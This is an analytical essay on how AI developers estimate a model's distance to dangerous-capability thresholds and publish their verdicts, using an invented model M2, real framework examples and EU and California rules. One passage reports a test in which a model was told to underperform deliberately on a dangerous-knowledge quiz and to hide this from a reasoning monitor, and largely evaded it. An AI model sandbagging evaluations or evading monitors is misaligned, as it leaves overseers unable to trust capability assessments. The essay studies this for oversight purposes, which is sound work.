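No trend stays reliable for long, so developers have to repeat their forecasts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, proposes regular forecasts to the chief executive and a consultation with an outside auditor every three to six months. It also calls for developers to estimate how much more training computation would take a model past a threshold. That estimate stays valid if the company buys chips faster than planned, although a new training method would still invalidate it.

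M2's team will repeat its forecast at the next test, in four months. At 0.15 levels a month, the best model should then be at level 3.46. The low and high ends of the team's range give 3.26 and 3.86. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.25 levels. If the errors are independent, the measured rate will have a standard error of √2 × 0.25 / 4 ≈ 0.09 levels a month, more than half the rate. Running both models on the same tasks would cancel part of that error, because an unusually easy or hard task would shift both scores in the same direction.

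## How developers have turned the evidence into a verdict

M2's team will know more after the next test, but its managers have to decide now whether to release the model. To reach a verdict, developers reduce a set of uncertain measurements to one of three answers, each with agreed consequences.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model is below the threshold | Keeps its existing safeguards |
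| Cannot rule out | The model could be on either side | Applies the stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| Reached | The model has the dangerous ability | Applies the stronger safeguards because its framework requires them |

Companies do not always distinguish between finding that a model has reached a threshold and being unable to rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states in its opening summary of dangerous capabilities that the model "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. In the detailed section that follows, OpenAI explains that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and may change this classification after laboratory studies. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached High, when it had only been unable to rule that out.

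"Not reached" is ambiguous too. It can mean the developer has strong evidence that the model falls short, or only that no test has indicated otherwise.

### Who decides, and how they weigh the evidence

OpenAI staff compile the test results, and anything that affects how far to trust them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the resulting decisions. OpenAI has no formula for combining tests, trials and expert opinion. Its framework instead calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

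Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before releasing the model, they shared their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

The two companies assign the burden of proof differently. To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to argue that it had identified the most likely routes to harm, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. At OpenAI, it can be enough for automated scores to fall below the indicative thresholds, which are levels set in advance.

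Anthropic had good reason to set a stricter rule, since failed tests are weaker evidence than successful ones. Irregular gave Astra seven challenges of its hardest grade and Astra solved none, but a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from an automated monitor that read its reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. It had caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not see Astra hide its reasoning in this test unless told to evade the monitor, but the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret.

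### What each mistake would cost

A developer can be wrong in two ways. It can apply stronger safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, which costs money, delays the release and hinders legitimate users. Or it can release a model that has crossed the threshold without those safeguards. Let C be the loss from needless safeguards, H the harm from missing a crossing, and p the probability that the model has crossed.

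- Without the stronger safeguards, the expected loss is p × H.
- With them, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because they are needless only if the model is below the threshold.

Precaution is the better choice when the first loss is larger than the second, which means when

p / (1 − p) > C / H

For M2, the five experts' median estimate of p is 20%, so the left-hand side is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The team should therefore treat the threshold as crossed if a miss would be more than four times as bad as needless safeguards.

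| Probability that M2 has crossed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution pays if H is more than | 19 × C | 9 × C | 4 × C | 2.3 × C | 0.67 × C |

H includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of the total harm, that total must exceed eight times C for precaution to be worthwhile at 20%.

Suppose the team judges that a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Precaution is then justified at any probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Even the most sceptical expert's estimate of 5% is slightly above that, so the mean and the median lead to the same decision.

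To rule out a crossing, the team would have to bring the probability below 4.8%, which means cutting the odds by a factor of five, from 0.25 to 0.05. Two more weeks of elicitation without improvement would only halve the odds. Three such rounds would be enough if their results were independent, but the same testers using similar methods would probably miss the same things each time. The team can reach the verdict "cannot rule out" with the evidence it already has.

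### The verdict on M2

The team's statement on its invented model brings the earlier results together:

> M2 has passed the warning level. Our trial with untrained people was inconclusive. We think there is about a 20% chance that M2 is already over the threshold. If it is not, our central estimate is that our best model will cross it in 7.6 months, with a range of 2.6 to 16.4 months.

The developer's verdict is that it "cannot rule out" that M2 has reached the threshold. It promised to have safeguards in place before releasing any model that reaches it, so it holds M2 back for the three months it needs to finish them.

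The 20% determines whether M2 needs the safeguards. The 7.6 months helps managers plan for M2's successors, and would be irrelevant if M2 had already crossed the threshold. Readers need both figures, because the months alone could make them think the developer had plenty of time, and they couldn't learn from the 20% alone how soon the next model might remove the doubt.

The developer could also look for a less burdensome precaution. If releasing M2 only to customers whose identity it had checked were a tenth as burdensome as a three-month delay and prevented as much harm, it would be justified even if a miss were only 0.4 times as bad as the delay.

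### OpenAI and biology in 2025

OpenAI described in words how close its models were to its High threshold for biology well before it treated one as having reached it. In February 2025, it wrote in the system card for its research tool, deep research, that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April, it wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, but that systems able to create such risks would come soon. OpenAI later recalled that its models were approaching the High threshold in June, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High.

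"On the cusp" turned out to mean about five months, and "soon" about three. Readers could not have known this from the phrases alone, but the warnings were useful to OpenAI, which had its safeguards ready when it needed them.

It is harder to say whether the forecast was correct, because OpenAI did not find that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold. It took the same approach with GPT-5 in August. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company says it lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and has chosen to be cautious. The laboratory trial that summer, which included OpenAI's models, found no significant difference between novices with and without AI. The threshold refers to "meaningful" help, so even that result does not settle whether the models were below it.

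More than a year later, the verdict was still precautionary. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of the knowledge a novice would need in a laboratory, each with an indicative threshold for High.

| Test | Raw score | Counting refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
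| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The model passed three of the four, but it passed the multiple-choice test only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This gives a sensible upper bound on what a model might know, but it also means that training a model to refuse more questions can raise its adjusted score. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of its biology scores to safety training, not to greater ability, so a reader who took those jumps as progress would overestimate how far the model had moved.

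### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reached the same kind of verdict in May 2025, but supported it with a number. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 in the planning trial was too close to the tolerable limit of 2.8 for the company to rule out the weapons threshold, which it had done for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at the second level.

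Once Anthropic had decided to act as though a model had crossed one threshold, the policy also required it to confirm that the model was sufficiently far below the next. For weapons, the next threshold was substantial help to a state programme with its own experts. Without this check, a developer could apply the third level of safeguards to a model that needed the fourth.

Anthropic had warned in a footnote to the policy that there could be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. The stronger safeguards alone therefore did not show outsiders that Opus 4 was near the threshold, but the trial result did.

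Opus 4 may or may not have needed the early safeguards, but they were in place well before Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give attackers significant uplift in biology. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a capability level, but its later analysis found that the model had not.

### Astra and the Critical level for cybersecurity

OpenAI's verdicts on cybersecurity in 2026 came much faster. On 9 July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The August announcement described Sol as High "rather than Critical" but did not say how far below Critical Sol had been.

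The two announcements were only 29 days apart, but Sol was still well below the threshold in ability. OpenAI reports that Sol solved one and Astra ten of 22 challenges that involved exploiting flaws in software components inspired by ones in OpenAI's internal systems. In Irregular's largest set, which had 226 challenges, Sol solved 34 and Astra 86. Sol was close to the threshold in time because the next model was much better. An estimate of the remaining gap in ability would therefore have made Sol look safer than an estimate in days.

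OpenAI reached its August verdict within a few days of the test results. It paused some of the work on Astra and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

The verdict caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Astra was not involved in that incident.

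On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical. It cited three main pieces of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength.

The first was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

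The second was OpenAI's newer version of the test, which contains 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it, more than three times Sol's 11.5%, according to noze. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but neither score shows whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, because OpenAI does not say what score on this test would meet it.

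The third piece of evidence came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to try again on that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

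These tests showed the ability directly, on real products and with previously unknown flaws. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but that result is too weak to contradict these tests, and its testers did see attacks succeed on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

Later evidence supports the verdict. A model also qualifies as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network tests something similar. Astra completed 11 runs on it before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These results appeared on 1 December, three months after OpenAI released the model.

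The early warning mattered because OpenAI was less prepared for Critical than it had intended to be. Its April 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would be adequate at that level, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model got there. Astra reached Critical while that version was still in force. OpenAI had started tightening its controls in August, so it could release Astra two days after the final verdict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added.

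The speed of the release also raises some concern, because the people who judged the safeguards sufficient had a finished product waiting, and OpenAI made both judgements itself. It did initially limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Thresholds that models have not reached

The clearest published distances are to OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology. A model reaches it if it can help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or make a biological threat without human help. OpenAI uses four laboratory-based prediction tests as proxies for part of that ability. It chose indicative thresholds for the tests after discussing them internally and consulting outside experts, and it calls these thresholds preliminary. On three of the tests, a higher score is better.

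| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which cells certain viruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

On the fourth test, where lower is better, Astra's best score was 12.58 and the threshold was 9.40. Astra passed none of the four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

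A model can approach a threshold much faster on some tests than on others. If every new model improved as much as Astra did over Sol, the protein score would reach its threshold after two more models and the cell-entry score after 15, but the viral-shell score would never reach its threshold. Which of these estimates matters depends on whether an expert would need all three skills. OpenAI also lists obstacles that these tests do not cover, such as coming up with the idea and doing the laboratory work.

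A low score can come from the test itself, as appears to have happened with one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0% and the weaker Sol 7.6%, although random guessing would presumably have scored about 20%. A score below chance suggests that the model had trouble with the format, so it is poor evidence that Astra lacks the skill.

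OpenAI's verdict on automated AI research changed within one release. In September, GPT-6 Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI judged this to be below its High threshold, which it defines as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It did not forecast when a model would reach that threshold. On 17 November, 75 days later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it judged to have reached High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this.

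The admission added little to OpenAI's obligations. Under the framework, a model at High for self-improvement needs strong security controls, which OpenAI already had to have because its models were rated High in biology and cybersecurity. Reaching Critical would add far more, because it could require OpenAI to halt development. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for tests of both High and Critical in biology. For self-improvement, it has headings for tests of High and for additional assessments, but none for Critical.

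Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much higher than OpenAI's High threshold, because it requires AI to replace the research staff or double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below it. Two models of similar ability could therefore receive different verdicts because the companies define their thresholds differently.

### Whether precaution replaces measurement

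The case for acting early is strong when overlooking a crossed threshold would be very harmful and tests are slow. Astra's 25 days are the best example. Precaution also gets easier with practice, because a company can reuse most of its safeguards on the next model. This reuse lowers C in the decision rule, so a smaller probability is enough to justify the safeguards.

But the same rule can lead a team to take precautions instead of measuring further. M2's team could spend two weeks on further elicitation, which would move the 20% estimate to either 11% or 43%. The team should apply safeguards in both cases if a miss is more than eight times as bad as needless safeguards, and in neither case if it is less than 1.3 times as bad. The result can change the decision only if the ratio is between 1.3 and eight, and the team has put it at 20. A manager considering only this release would have no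 reason to fund the work.

OpenAI's biology verdict looks like an example of this. The company has treated models as High since July 2025, and by September 2026 it thought two of its four tests might be saturated. By then, its tests for High could do little to distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far past it. OpenAI kept measuring, but replaced older tests for Critical with new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. A better measurement of Critical could now change what the company does.

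Needless safeguards can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. If such limits leave hospitals with flaws that a model could have found, C is larger than the cost of a delayed release, and the developer needs a higher probability to justify the limits.

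Precaution is even less attractive when the required response is a halt. If stopping development cost M2's developer ten times as much as adding safeguards, a miss would be only twice as costly as a needless halt. The probability that M2 had crossed the threshold would then have to exceed one in three to justify halting, so at 20% the developer would carry on. For the most serious thresholds, a company therefore cannot count on cheap precaution to make up for weak tests, and it will also have the strongest financial reason to read uncertain results as reassuring.

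M2's team decides to do the two weeks of elicitation anyway while it finishes the safeguards. The result will not change the verdict on M2 but will affect the forecast for its successors.

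## Why distance estimates are seldom published

The developer in the invented example explained its verdict on M2 with a probability, a number of months and a range. Real developers rarely publish all three. They usually announce which side of a threshold a model is on, sometimes with a phrase about how near the model is to the threshold.

### How rare the estimates are

The most systematic evidence comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. The median overall score was 18%, and overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

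The study covers developers' frameworks rather than the reports they publish with each model, so it does not count distance estimates directly. It does show that few developers have what they would need to make one. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. None expressed its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance.

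These scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, a developer cannot give a numerical distance to a threshold it has not put on any scale.

Reports on individual models come closer.

| Model | Threshold | Nearest thing to a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Automated AI research | A score "substantially below the alert threshold" |
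| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons | Uplift of 2.53, against a tolerable limit of 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biology, Critical level | Four test scores, each with an indicative threshold |

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro does not specify whether "substantially" means that the model has a tenth of the required score or two-thirds of it. Readers can calculate the gap for Opus 4 and Astra, but neither company seems to have said how much further improvement the gap represents, or given a range for it. METR, not the developer, made the most explicit forecasts, which were for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Nobody appears to have counted such estimates across all published model reports, so "seldom" is a judgement based on prominent examples.

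### Six explanations, and how good they are

Developers have said little about why they seldom publish distance estimates. Some possible reasons are documented, and others are inferred from the companies' incentives.

There is some published evidence that developers lack an agreed scale. Google DeepMind describes its threat models for automated AI research as "abstract, uncertain, and novel" and says it does not try to model the resulting risk quantitatively. It set its thresholds for automated AI research by overall judgement. But a developer can choose a scale without industry-wide agreement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, converts a prose threshold about damaging autonomous cyberattacks into 50% success on hacking tasks that take a median expert eight hours. If a model's 50% horizon on such tasks is two hours, it is log₂(8 / 2)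 = 2 doublings from the threshold.

The template's threshold for biological weapons works less well. A model is presumed to have reached it if it scores about as well on proxy tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless later evidence shows otherwise. But the developers' judgments about all three models were only precautionary, and Google DeepMind later cleared Deep Think. These models' scores may therefore set the threshold too low, which would make newer models look closer to the dangerous capability than they are.

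A second explanation is that the companies' rules require only a verdict on whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind says the main goal of its risk assessments is to identify models that have reached a critical level. The link between this goal and the lack of published distance estimates is an inference. The company's staff still have to judge how far a model is from that level when they consider raising an alert threshold, so publishing their judgement would take little extra work.

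Developers may also worry that someone will hold an estimate against them. This is an inference, since no company has given it as a reason, but the incentive is real. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can create legal liability. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack. The timing looks bad, but it does not establish why xAI removed the thresholds.

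A company will look careless if it forecasts twelve months and crosses the threshold in three, but it may alarm its customers if it forecasts three months. Still, a range with stated assumptions is easier to defend than a confident "far below". Stelling and colleagues also argue that this kind of liability reflects the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

Google withholds details of its threat models for fear of helping attackers. That fear is a much weaker reason to withhold a distance estimate, because knowing that M2 is 1.14 levels from a threshold does not help anyone attack a hospital. A breakdown by skill might help, because an intruder who is good at avoiding detection would learn that M2 could supply the other skills. That is a reason to publish the total but keep the breakdown confidential.

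Estimates also go out of date quickly. Twenty-nine days after calling GPT-5.6 Sol "High", OpenAI was unable to rule out Critical for its successor. If M2's team took seven weeks to publish its estimate of 7.6 months, more than a fifth of that time would already have passed. This may discourage developers from publishing estimates, but that is only an inference, and an expiry date would largely solve the problem. Companies do publish verdicts of "below the threshold", even though these can go out of date just as fast.

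The best objection to publishing an estimate is that a precise figure can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four challenges that tested its ability to act stealthily. If the challenges are a random sample of such tasks, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 81%, so "25%" on its own would suggest far too much certainty. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from vague wording in the threshold. Researchers have documented this concern, and Murray's group, for example, advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its cyber risk models. The concern may explain why developers seldom publish estimates, but that is again an inference.

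Publishing the range deals with most of this objection, although journalists may still quote only the midpoint. Replacing the number with "substantially below" leaves the uncertainty in place and hides its size from readers.

Distance estimates are probably seldom published more because no one demands them than because they are technically difficult. Difficulty of measurement is a good explanation for why an estimate has a wide range, but not for why there is no estimate at all. Anthropic produced numerical limits for Opus 4 when it had to decide on safeguards, and OpenAI set scores in advance for its biology tests.

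### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

European rules do require a distance estimate, expressed as time. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The relevant rules are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's copy). The chapter calls levels of danger "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds.

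A developer that signs the Code must define measurable capability tiers for each of four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. At least one tier for each risk must be one that the model has not reached.

The developer must then add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for several kinds of error, including improvements after the assessment and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. The developer also has to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which it can do only if it has kept its old estimates.

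Finally, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. M2's range of 2.6 to 16.4 months would be acceptable in form if the team explained where the anchor and the rate of progress came from.

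CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable but requires them to set the criteria in advance, so that they cannot relax them just before a release. The Code doesn't fix the size of the safety margin. It also lets developers express the level of risk in words such as "moderate", although the tiers themselves have to be measurable.

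The rule on timelines also has a gap, because it refers to tiers that models have "already reached" but not to tiers that a developer merely cannot rule out. OpenAI has treated its models as High in biology since July 2025 without establishing that they are. If High counts as reached, the company has to estimate when a model will reach Critical. Otherwise, it could give a date for High instead, and regulators would learn much less about the more dangerous level.

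The public seldom sees these estimates mainly because they go to the regulator. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it or any update. They must normally also give the Office a report on each model by the time they release it, including the conditions under which their reasons for considering the model safe would no longer hold. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

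The European Commission (2025) published a list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had not signed as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

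Signatories have published frameworks, and Anthropic added a separate compliance framework in December 2025. But it is not clear that any company has published its timelines, although METR's template has a section for them. If a public summary contains no timeline, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed it or never made one.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's law requires more public disclosure but less measurement. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, sets out these large developers' duties.

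California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

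| | EU Code, for signatories | California's SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | The developer describes how it sets and assesses them |
| Safety margin | Required, but the developer chooses the size | Not required |
| Time to the next threshold | An estimate with reasons and uncertainties | Not required |
| Public information | Summaries where necessary, with removals | Framework and summaries of results, with redactions |
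| Confidential information | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of risks from internal use |

A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a verdict and a summary of the evidence. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, committee amendments in an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold, but not how far below it other models were. The Assembly also records that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

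California's law defines the harm more precisely than the companies do. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people. A model could therefore be well below OpenAI's threshold and already pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition, so its distance from one threshold can't be used as an estimate of its distance from the other.

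SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong should be exempt if the developer had sensible grounds for it. A developer that redacts its published documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years.

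California has not yet settled how much detail it will expect in companies' frameworks under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check what they say. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The choice also matters outside California because SB 53 has already inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

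So far, outside checking is less developed than disclosure. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no California law requires them to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification by 16 November. An outside verifier could test an estimate with a stated anchor and range much more easily than a statement such as "substantially below".

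### Publishing for everyone or reporting to governments

In a proposal published by the think tank CSIS, Musheno suggests that we "measure distance to harm" separately for each kind of attacker. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an attacker's resources as a ladder. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how much harm it would do. A novice starts near the bottom of the ladder, while a criminal group or a state already has many of the rungs, such as money, equipment and expertise. An AI model adds some of the missing rungs, and the distance is made up of those still missing.

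Musheno wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the tests with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts. The tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Evaluators would report which obstacle the model weakens and which human or physical obstacles remain. They would also consider whether the same ability helps defenders.

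Musheno describes a recent genome design experiment that shows why one distance is not enough. Researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and expert staff. Similar tools could bring a well-equipped laboratory much closer to a dangerous result while leaving a novice almost as far away as before.

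If the team set a second threshold for experienced intruders and found that a model at level 3.2 would meet it, M2 would be 1.14 levels from the threshold for untrained people but only 0.34 from the new one. A hospital that saw only the first figure would underestimate the danger. CSIS's ladder does not provide units for this comparison, because money, equipment and expertise are not equal steps. Evaluators would still need a task ladder or a human trial to measure the distances.

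Publication would also let outsiders find mistakes. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had disclosed how it worked. Over several years, readers could compare a company's forecasts with what happened and learn how far to trust its next forecast. They could also see when a company had changed its threshold, which is hard to detect if the company publishes only "not reached".

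Governments can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the one skill a model still lacks, and companies may be more candid in private. A public announcement that one company is three months from automating AI research might also encourage its rivals to hurry, although this is speculation. Musheno recommends a compromise in which developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for auditing, but no instructions that would help with misuse or intellectual property theft.

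Reporting estimates privately works only if the recipient can evaluate them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier developments and work out the implications for the Office. A regulator without such staff could miss a serious error that outside researchers would have caught had the estimate been published.

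A developer could combine the two kinds of disclosure by publishing the threshold's definition, the overall distance and its range, and giving governments the threat model, the test tasks and the results for each skill. The arguments for secrecy mostly concern the material that would go to governments, and threshold definitions are already public in most frameworks.

### What a useful estimate would contain

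The statement M2's team wrote with its verdict would not meet this standard. It gave a 20% chance of a crossing and a central estimate of 7.6 months, but did not define the threshold or explain how the team had located it. A version outsiders could check would need at least six things.

| Element | Entry for the invented model M2 |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the threshold | Untrained people with the model disable a practice hospital network at least three times as often as those with internet access but no AI |
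| Scale | A task ladder with six levels. M2 completes half the tasks at level 2.86 |
| Anchor | Level 4.0, from five experts who had seen an inconclusive trial with 80 people |
| Range | From already past the threshold to 1.7 levels below it, with 80% confidence |
| Expiry date | The next full test, in four months, or the arrival of a stronger model if that is sooner |
| What would change it | Two more weeks of elicitation, a larger human trial or a new training method |

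The range needs the most care. With the experts' doubts about the tests included, the 80% range is 0.64 ± 1.28 × 0.84, or about −0.4 to 1.7 levels. The negative end means that M2 may already have crossed the threshold, which is consistent with the experts' 20%. If the team counted only the uncertainty in M2's score and in the anchor, the range would be 1.14 ± 1.28 × 0.46, or about 0.55 to 1.73 levels, and readers would conclude that M2 was almost certainly below the threshold.

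The last row should show how far each result would move the estimate, where the team can work that out. For the two weeks of elicitation, the team already puts the chance of a crossing at 11% if the score does not improve and 43% if it does. Publishing both figures before the work begins would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away. When the estimate expires, the team should publish the old one beside the new one, so that readers can see whether the gap closed as fast as forecast.
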